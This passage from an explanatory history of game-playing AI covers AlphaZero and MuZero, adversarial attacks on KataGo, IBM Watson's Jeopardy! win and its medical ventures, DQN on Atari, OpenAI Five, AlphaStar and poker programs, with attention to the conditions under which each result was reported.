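AlphaGo Zero's new design probably contributed more strength than the absence of human games did, although the latter is the most famous part of this result. In DeepMind's tests, the Lee version rated 3739, Master 4858 and AlphaGo Zero 5185. Master had the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. It still achieved more than three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over the Lee version. In a separate test on fixed training data, changing to a residual network and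 combining the two networks each added about 600 points.

AlphaZero, from December 2017, applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it differed from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go position doesn't change its value, which isn't true in chess. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry. It also allowed for draws and used the same search settings in every game, except that it scaled the random exploration to the number of legal moves. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, though timelines often describe AlphaZero as one program that mastered all three.

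| Used by the program | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search settings tuned for Go | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero still depended on search. Its network was rated 3055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, about 2,100 points lower than with search and slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

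In chess, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate training games, and a single chip would have needed over two years to generate as many.

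Critics objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had no opening book and little memory for a program running 64 parallel searches, and the fixed minute per move prevented it from saving time for difficult positions. In a further 1,200 games that started from popular human openings, AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24. DeepMind then ran a fairer match of 1,000 games, with more memory for Stockfish and three hours per side, and published the results in 2018. AlphaZero won a smaller share of the games but still beat Stockfish, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

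Alpha-beta search remained useful after this result. In 2020 Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and became much stronger after adopting a small neural network, which avoided the old problem of slow networks because it was designed to run quickly on ordinary processors.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in November 2019, looked ahead using a learned model of the game instead of the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how a move would change that list, and a third uses the list to suggest moves and estimate the result. MuZero searches through these predicted lists instead of real positions. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go and set records on Atari video games without being given their rules. In board games, MuZero still received a list of the legal moves in the actual position, and its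 training games enforced the rules.

### Strong Go programs that lose to bad Go

Wang and colleagues (2022) found the kind of weakness that Tesauro had feared in self-taught programs. They found it in KataGo, a free Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

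Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending games too early under a scoring rule that people rarely use, and some Go players dismissed it as a technicality. The later "cyclic" attack wins by capturing stones. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A human player would usually see the danger several moves earlier.

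*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recounts that the attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because its strategy works on KataGo but is otherwise bad Go. Since KataGo beats amateurs who play normally, the three can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat several top programs convincingly without a computer's help. More search did not solve the problem. The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, over 6,000 times as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training.

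This is probably because strong programs rarely build such rings when they play themselves, so the network trains on few examples of them. Searching deeper with the same network repeats the misjudgement unless the search reaches the capture.

KataGo's developers treated the weakness as a gap in the training data and added positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests the result:

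| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further repairs | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs made the attack less reliable, but in both cases retraining the attacker was enough for it to win more than half the games again. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and repair, and replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, but new attacks beat these versions too. The transformer's failure suggests that the weakness does not come only from how convolutional networks process the board.

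KataGo can still be called "superhuman" in the sense that it beats anyone who simply tries to play good Go, but that doesn't mean that no human can win. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a fixed copy, a chance no human champion gives an opponent. But a person who repeatedly lost to the same trick would soon learn to avoid it, whereas two rounds of retraining did not fix the weakness in KataGo.

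Likewise, the earlier records of 60–0 against professionals and 100–0 against another program show only how well the programs did against opponents of that kind, none of whom were looking for this weakness. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test whether the version that beat Lee Sedol had the same weakness.

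## How did Watson win at Jeopardy!, and what followed?

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a game that required it to deal with almost any subject. A chess or Go program can list every legal move, but nobody can list every possible answer to a question in ordinary English. Early question-answering programs therefore kept to narrow subjects. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) mentions one from 1961 that answered questions about baseball statistics.

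In *Jeopardy!*, three players compete over boards of 30 clues. The host reads each clue aloud, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one costs the same amount, so players need to judge within seconds how likely they are to be right. Players also bet on three hidden clues per game (Daily Doubles) and on a last clue (Final Jeopardy).

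IBM first tried its existing question-answering program, PIQUANT, on 500 old clues. It answered 13% of them correctly, and only 47% of the few on which it was most confident. A team of about 20 people under David Ferrucci then built a new system, DeepQA.

### One clue, step by step

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to show how DeepQA scored evidence. The whole process had five steps:

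1. **Question analysis.** The program parses the sentence and looks for the words that the answer would replace, here "He". These words also suggest the type of answer, in this case a man.
2. **Candidate answers.** Several search engines look through stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, because Watson had no internet access during play. Names and titles from the results become candidates. There are several hundred, and a quick check reduces them to about 100. For roughly 15% of clues the right answer was not among the top 250 candidates, which left Watson almost no chance.
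3. **Evidence.** The program searches again for each candidate, with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For Nixon it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".
4. **Scoring.** More than 50 separate components, called scorers, rate the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, and another measures the longest similar stretch, such as the date. Neither can separate Nixon from Ford, since both names are in the same sentence. A third compares the grammar and finds that Nixon is the one who received the pardon.
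5. **Weighting.** A formula combines the scores into a confidence for each candidate. Training on old clues with known answers sets the weight of each scorer.

A simplified version of the last step, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Scorer | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Longest similar stretch | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Grammar | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
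| **Weighted sum, minus 3.5** | | **1.6** | **−1.6** |
| **Confidence** | | **83%** | **17%** |

An S-shaped function turns each sum into a confidence. If the clue is worth $800, buzzing with 83% confidence gains an average of 0.83 × 800 − 0.17 × 800 = $528. By this simple calculation, buzzing gains money on average whenever the confidence is above 50%, but the best threshold also depends on the scores. A player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to buzz on the last clue before Final Jeopardy, however low the confidence, because otherwise the leader can bet nothing in Final Jeopardy and still win.

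On a single processor, all this took two hours per clue. The team spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, which reduced the time to between three and five seconds.

Despite its name, DeepQA was not a deep learning system. People designed its components, more than 100 techniques in all, and machine learning mainly set the weight given to each one. Image-recognition programs before AlexNet similarly combined hand-designed features with a trained classifier.

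Watson used a small neural network, but only for betting. Gerald Tesauro helped to develop it with a method similar to the one he had used for TD-Gammon. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how the network learned from millions of simulated games to estimate Watson's chance of winning, given the scores and the clues left. For every possible bet, the program compared the chances after a right and a wrong answer. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its opponents had $4,200 each, and its confidence was 75%. The calculation favoured a bet of about $9,300, but a limit on risk reduced it to $6,700. At 45% confidence, the best bet would have been the minimum of $5. In simulations, this method raised Watson's share of wins from 61% to 67%.

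### From 13% to champion level

Ferrucci and colleagues tracked two numbers, the share of clues the program attempted and the share of those it got right.

| Player | Clues attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winners of the show | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

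The table overstates Watson's performance relative to the human players, because their figures count only clues on which they buzzed in first, while Watson had no competition in these tests. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that the ten best players in the show's history tried to buzz on 85.5% of clues and knew the answer to 91.5% of those. By these estimates, the Watson of 2010 was still behind the best players in both the share of clues it tried to answer and its accuracy on them.

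Watson improved through many small changes. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, and Ferrucci and colleagues stress that no single algorithm dominated. Looking up the answer directly in a database, for instance, worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

Watson then played practice games against former contestants in a replica of the studio. It won 47 of 73 games against ordinary contestants. After further improvements, it won 39 of 55 against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

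### The match of February 2011

Watson played a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players ever. IBM and the show recorded the match in January 2011 and broadcast it over three evenings in February.

| | First game | Second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

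The second game was closer than the final scores suggest. At one point Jennings led Watson by $15,000 to $6,273 (HPCwire, *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series*, 2011). IBM's researchers told the *New York Times* that the match might have come down to the last clue if Jennings had won another key Daily Double (Markoff, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, 2011). Two games are also weak evidence of how well a program answers questions, as Ferrucci's team had warned beforehand. The 55 games against strong players are better evidence.

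Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Ferrucci explained that many texts headed "U.S. cities" lead to answers that are not American cities, so the program had put little weight on the category. Watson's confidence was very low and it had bet only $947, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

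### Was the contest fair?

Most of the criticism was about the buzzer. Players may press it only after a light comes on, and pressing too early locks them out for a fraction of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press within 10 milliseconds. People can beat that only by anticipating the light, which risks a lockout.

IBM's researchers acknowledged that this had helped, but said Watson did not anticipate the light and buzzed more slowly when it was less confident. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, recounts in SmartData Collective's *WSJ questions and comments about Watson* that the show's producers also made IBM build a mechanical finger to press a real button. Rutter and Jennings said the machine's speed was not necessarily unfair.

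Watson still had a large advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that when Watson and two top-class human players all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three had equal reflexes. Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson edges Harvard students in Jeopardy quiz* quotes a comment, apparently by Jennings, that without this edge Watson was not yet good enough to beat top human players.

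The ten best players were right on 80.5% of Daily Doubles, which only one player can answer and that player must answer. Watson got 75.4% right when it had to answer every clue, according to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026). Daily Doubles also tend to be among the harder clues. The match therefore showed that Watson was better at *Jeopardy!*, but probably not that it knew more answers than its opponents.

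Watson also received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen, which IBM considered equivalent to reading it. A commenter on a UMBC page objected that people find it hard to read a clue while the host is speaking, so Watson could have had a head start of a second or two.

IBM and the producers excluded clues with pictures or sound, and clues that need spoken instructions from the host, because these were outside the scope of the project. This removed tasks that people find easy but Watson could not attempt. IBM also worried that the show's writers might write clues that exploited Watson's weaknesses, so a third party picked the clues at random from shows that had been written but never broadcast.

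### Watson in medicine

IBM had hoped from the start to sell the technology, and the Los Angeles Times article *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011) lists hospitals and call centres as intended customers. IBM planned to announce an assistant for doctors the day after the last broadcast, with Columbia University and the University of Maryland as partners. Markoff reported that the assistant might be available in as little as 18 months.

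Cancer became the main focus. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it in 2016 without putting it into clinical use, according to a university audit. IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It reached hospitals in several countries and sorted a patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

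Most published evaluations measured how often the product agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies with 2,463 patients and found agreement in about four in five cases. The rate varied widely, even for the same disease. For colorectal cancer, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% among 250 patients in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9% among 175 patients. The 66.9% includes cases where the program listed the doctors' choice only "for consideration". It labelled their choice "recommended" in 44% of cases and "not recommended" in 20%.

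Agreement is also a poor measure of medical value. A program that always agreed with the doctors would not improve any decision, and a disagreement does not show who was right. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* notes that disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, and that cost was the main reason for them in one Chinese review.

Other evidence was more clearly negative. *IBM's Watson versus cancer* (Gorski, 2017) contrasts IBM's promise to revolutionise cancer treatment with an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that the product had fallen far short. In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

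In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the health division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. *What Happened to IBM Watson* says IBM had spent over $4 billion on acquisitions for the division, and the encyclopedia article *IBM Watson* gives the sale price as $1 billion. Much of what IBM sold came from companies it had bought, so the price is weak evidence of the value of the quiz program's technology.

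Watson beat two of the best players under conditions that both sides had accepted, so IBM's claim about the contest was correct. But the win did not show that the same approach would soon be useful to doctors, and the team's own experiments gave a reason for caution. On questions from TREC, a standard US test with simpler wording than *Jeopardy!*, DeepQA got 51% right in 2010 before IBM adapted it and 67% afterwards. Adapting it required training questions with known answers. IBM had thousands of these from *Jeopardy!*, each with one accepted answer, but the best treatment for a cancer patient is often uncertain, and doctors may learn only years later whether a decision was good.

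Despite Watson's failure in medicine, IBM counted 40,000 Watson customers, according to a 2021 article reposted on Slashdot, and many of them used its software to automate customer service. By then, however, Watson was a brand name for a collection of business tools, so these sales are weak evidence that the quiz program's technology had a market.

### What later systems kept and dropped

Like Watson and many programs before it, later question-answering programs searched a large collection of texts before answering, but they dropped most of the hand-designed components around that search. *FARSIQA* (2025) traces the change from separate stages of question analysis, search and answer extraction to neural networks that find the answer in a retrieved passage, and then to language models that write the answer from retrieved text. This last method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

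Such a system would turn the clue about the pardon into a list of numbers, look for passages with similar lists, and give those passages to a language model, which would write "Nixon". It needs no list of candidate answers and no hand-written scorer for grammar. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), researchers in 2020 also trained the search and the writing together, so the search could improve based on which passages led to good answers.

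A language model can even answer clues without the search. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* tested Qwen2.5-14B, a free 9-gigabyte model, on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues. It got 67.0% right under a matching rule that rejects some correct answers, not far below Watson's 75.4%. However, many of the clues have long been online, so the model may have seen some in training.

Newer systems have not clearly improved on Watson's ability to judge when not to answer. *GRACE* (2025) compared language models with human quiz players on questions that reveal one hint at a time. Even the strongest models were less confident than people in correct answers and more confident in wrong ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.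 A *Jeopardy!* player with this pattern would tend to lose money on the hardest clues, which are usually worth the most.

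## What did the Atari, StarCraft and Dota 2 systems achieve, and under what rules?

A chess or Go program has the rules built in, so it can work out exactly which position each move leads to. A program playing a video game usually can't do this, and it has to act several times a second, often without seeing what its opponent is doing. The benefit of a decision may appear only minutes later. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers built strong players of Atari games, *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* with deep reinforcement learning, which trains deep neural networks on rewards. The conditions varied a great deal, including which buttons a program could press and which characters its opponents could choose.

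### Learning the value of an action

TD-Gammon listed its legal moves and judged the positions they led to. A program that sees only the screen of an Atari game can't do this, because it doesn't know what pressing a button will do. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids the problem by learning a value for each action directly. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then always chooses the best action. After each action, the program corrects its estimate:

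```
new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" selects the highest-valued action a′ available there. As before, α is the learning rate. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program estimates the value of moving left at 4. It moves left, breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and estimates the value of the best action in the new situation at 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. With α at 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises to 4 + 0.1 × (5.95 − 4) = 4.195. As in TD-Gammon, the program updates each prediction using its next one.

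DeepMind's DQN, or deep Q-network, used a convolutional network to estimate these values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the design. The input is the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the four pass through three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. The network then outputs one value for each action.

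Two further features kept training stable:

- **Replay memory.** Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would see thousands of similar examples in a row. DQN stored its last million experiences and trained on random batches of 32. Long-Ji Lin had described the idea in 1992.
- **Target network.** The same weights produce both the estimate and the target. If raising the value of moving left also raised the next situation's value from 5 to 5.2, the target would move from 5.95 to about 6.15, and the program would be chasing its own corrections. DQN therefore calculated targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated every 10,000 steps.

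Experience replay mattered more to DQN's performance than the target network did. On *Breakout*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported a score of 317 with both features, 241 without the target network and 10 without replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also calls replay critical to DQN's success.

### Forty-nine Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, which achieved the best results to date on six of seven games. In 2015 Mnih's team extended the test to 49 games, using the same design and settings but training a separate network for each game. Each network played for the equivalent of about 38 days. The team compared the results with those of a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours.

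The team scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the tester's score was 100%. In *Boxing*, random play scored 0.1, the tester 4.3 and DQN 71.8, so DQN's result was (71.8 − 0.1) / (4.3 − 0.1), or about 1,700%.

| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | DQN on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
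| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| *Asteroids* | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| *Frostbite* | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| *Gravitar* | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN reached 75%, the team's threshold for human-level play, in 29 of the 49 games, and 100% in 23. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, is therefore wrong to credit it with human-level play in all 49. The median score was 93.5%. The mean was 241%, mostly because of a few games like *Boxing*, in which the tester barely beat random play.

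In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN explored by sometimes pressing random buttons, which almost never produces this sequence, so it received no rewards to learn from.

The results also depended on where each game began. In the original test, DQN started from nearly the same position every time, so it might have memorised a sequence of actions. A second test started from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play, and the median fell from 93.5% to 47.5%. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that DQN's result fell from 43% to 7% in *Alien*, and from 70% to slightly worse than random play in *Asterix*. The second test also allowed 30 minutes per game instead of five, so the starting positions may not explain the whole difference.

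### How later agents did on the hardest games

One improvement corrected a bias in the "max" step. If several actions are equally good but the estimates of their value contain random errors, the highest estimate is probably too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues derive a formula for the average overestimate, which is 0.89 for 18 equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their Double DQN used one network to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, which raised the median in the original test from 93.5% to 114.7%.

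According to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019), the median score over 57 games then rose quickly, from 79% for DQN to 434% for Ape-X, a 2018 program that ran many copies of each game at once. But in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), DQN and four improved versions all scored 0.0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore later solved the whole game. Its first version saved promising situations and restored the game to them, which a human player can't do.

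In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, explain that the program gave itself extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. A separate component learned how much to explore in each game and how far ahead to value rewards. They also argue that averages had hidden the lack of progress on hard games. A program that scores 500% on eight games, 200% on four and 0% on eight averages 240%, even though it fails completely at 40% of the games.

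MuZero had the highest mean and median scores of the four programs compared. But at the 5th percentile, which is about the third-worst of the 57 games, it scored 0.03%, compared with 117% for Agent57. A score of 100% matches an average human score, so Agent57's result doesn't show that it beat expert players.

### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and most of the map is hidden. A typical game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per game.

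*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program worked. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers from the game, such as the position and health of every visible unit, rather than the image on the screen. A human player could get almost all the same information, but only by clicking on different parts of the map. The program chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, and each action consisted of a command, a target and a few other details.

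Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The core of each copy was an LSTM layer with 4,096 units, which held 84% of the network's 159 million weights. The LSTM let the program use information that was no longer visible, such as where an enemy had disappeared.

The network learned by proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the probability of each action. If an action leads to more reward than the network predicted, training makes it more likely. To prevent a few lucky games from changing the program's behaviour too much, the method maximises the average of this quantity:

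```
min( ρ · A,  clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )
```

A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than predicted. ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 2 and the probability rises from 10% to 12%, the quantity rises from 2 to 2.4. At 15% it is still 2.4, so this result stops pushing the probability up once it passes 12%.

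The program learned entirely from self-play, apart from some data on which items people usually buy. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. In June 2018 OpenAI said the program played 180 years of games against itself every day.

It is hard to tell which of 20,000 decisions were good from a single reward at the end, so the team added rewards for events during the game. Each hero received 5 points for a win, a hero lost 1 point when it died, and destroying an enemy barracks was worth 6. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, so a barracks destroyed after half an hour earned only about 1.3 points. The heroes also shared part of their rewards. If one hero earned 2 points and its teammates nothing, a sharing level of 0.3 gave that hero 1.52 points and the others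 0.12 each. As training went on, the team raised the level to 1, which gave every hero an equal share.

These extra rewards built human knowledge of the game into a program that otherwise taught itself. In a small experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the program still learned to beat a simple hand-written opponent consistently, though much more slowly.

### Changing the network without starting again

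Training lasted ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules several times and the team kept improving the program. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so Berner and colleagues developed a technique, which they called "surgery", to transfer what the old network had learned to a new one.

To add a unit to a layer, for example, they gave it random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. The unit then has no effect on the next layer, so the enlarged network plays exactly as before. Training can gradually change the outgoing weights if the unit proves useful.

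This method didn't work when the team doubled the size of the LSTM layer in August 2018, because the layer's units feed back into each other. The team instead used random weights small enough not to weaken the program noticeably. They performed more than 20 such operations in all. A second network, trained from scratch on the final version of the game, later became stronger than the first with about a fifth of the training compute.

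OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for *Dota 2*, but found that the main thing it needed was scale.

### Defeats, a victory and a public test

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Four former professionals and another strong player | Won 2–1 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team | Lost |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | Lost |
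| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |

OpenAI (2018) reported that the program lost the third game of the first match after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month, the program lost twice at The International, Dota 2's world championship. Synced (2018) reports that it made more kills than paiN Gaming, 45 to 41, and won most of the group fights, but lost the game.

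The rules had changed just before those two games. Previously each hero had its own invulnerable courier to bring it supplies, so the program could attack almost without a break. At The International each team had one courier that could die, as in normal play. The program had trained under this rule for only six days, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the company didn't believe the change caused the defeats.

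Eight months later the program beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG was the reigning champion but probably no longer the best team. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, noted that one ranking placed OG 11th. He thought this mattered little, because a program that had reached semi-professional level would usually reach the top with more training.

The restrictions on the game are a more important qualification:

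- **Heroes.** Teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. That allows 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million in the full game.
- **Items.** Several items that let a player control more than one unit were not available.
- **Scripts.** Hand-written rules, not the network, bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier.

OG's players had trained for the full game, while the program had trained only on this version. In an experiment by Berner and colleagues, the early stages of training were only about 20% slower with 80 heroes, so a larger pool might have been feasible. But OpenAI never tested a full-strength version with all the heroes.

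The program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while people take roughly 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal. The team presented the program's reaction time as comparable to a human's, but people probably react more slowly during a complicated game.

After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

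The program lost 42 games, to 29 of the 3,193 teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the ten wins to split-pushing, which means attacking in several places and avoiding the large group fights at which the program excelled. The program could not adapt because OpenAI had switched off its learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out. Like KataGo, it had a very high win rate but also a weakness that some opponents could exploit repeatedly.

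### AlphaStar's league

*StarCraft II* is a war game in which each player builds a base, gathers resources and commands an army, again with most of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players by training on 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and it then improved through reinforcement learning.

Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in such a game. An early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and investment may beat the defence. A program that trains only against its latest version can learn each of these in turn and forget how to beat the last one. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league with three kinds of player:

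- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone, including old versions of all the players.
- **Main exploiters** looked only for weaknesses in the main agents.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

When a main agent played against the league's old versions, it mostly met the ones that often beat it. The chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to the square of that opponent's win rate against the agent. An opponent that won half its games against the agent therefore came up 25 times as often as one that won a tenth.

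In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Players objected that the program saw every visible part of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. It also acted very fast at critical moments, although its average rate of action was lower than the professionals'. DeepMind tested a later version under stricter conditions on the game's public ladder, where players compete for ratings, and published the results in *Nature* in October.

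| | Matches shown in January 2019 | Ladder test, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players on the European server |
| View | All visible areas at once | Through a camera |
| Limit on actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, not counting repeats |
| Factions | One of three | All three |
| Maps | One | Several |
| Result | 10–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

The January result supports a narrower claim, though it looks more impressive. Wünsch normally played a different faction, and both he and Komincz faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so neither could learn from his defeats. On the day of the announcement, Komincz beat a new version that had to use the in-game camera. That version had trained for only a week, so we can't tell from one loss how much the camera mattered.

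The ladder test showed that AlphaStar was better than almost all players under limits closer to human ones, but not that it could beat the best professionals, some of whom had higher ratings. Its opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to look for a weakness the way the *Dota 2* teams did.

### Hidden cards

Poker programs handled hidden information differently. A poker bet's value depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. If a player bets $100 into a pot of $100, the opponent has to risk $100 to win $200. When exactly one in three such bets is a bluff, calling gains nothing on average, so the opponent can't exploit the player by always calling or always folding. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, calculated strategies of this kind by playing against itself and making actions more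 likely when they would have done better than the ones it chose. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. In 2019 their next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 six-player hands against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Neither program used deep learning, and computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $150 on rented computers. These results are statistically stronger than most victories over champions, because both matches had thousands of hands and the researchers used a method that removes much of the luck of the cards. But the rules and stack sizes were fixed in both matches, and Pluribus's opponents were not allowed to cooperate against it.

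### How reliable were the reported scores?

Deep reinforcement learning starts from random weights and explores partly at random, so two runs of the same program can turn out very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues taught a simulated robot to run, training it ten times from scratch and changing only the random seed, the number that determines these random choices. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed so much that a reader might have taken them for results from different algorithms. Many papers of the time reported five runs or fewer.

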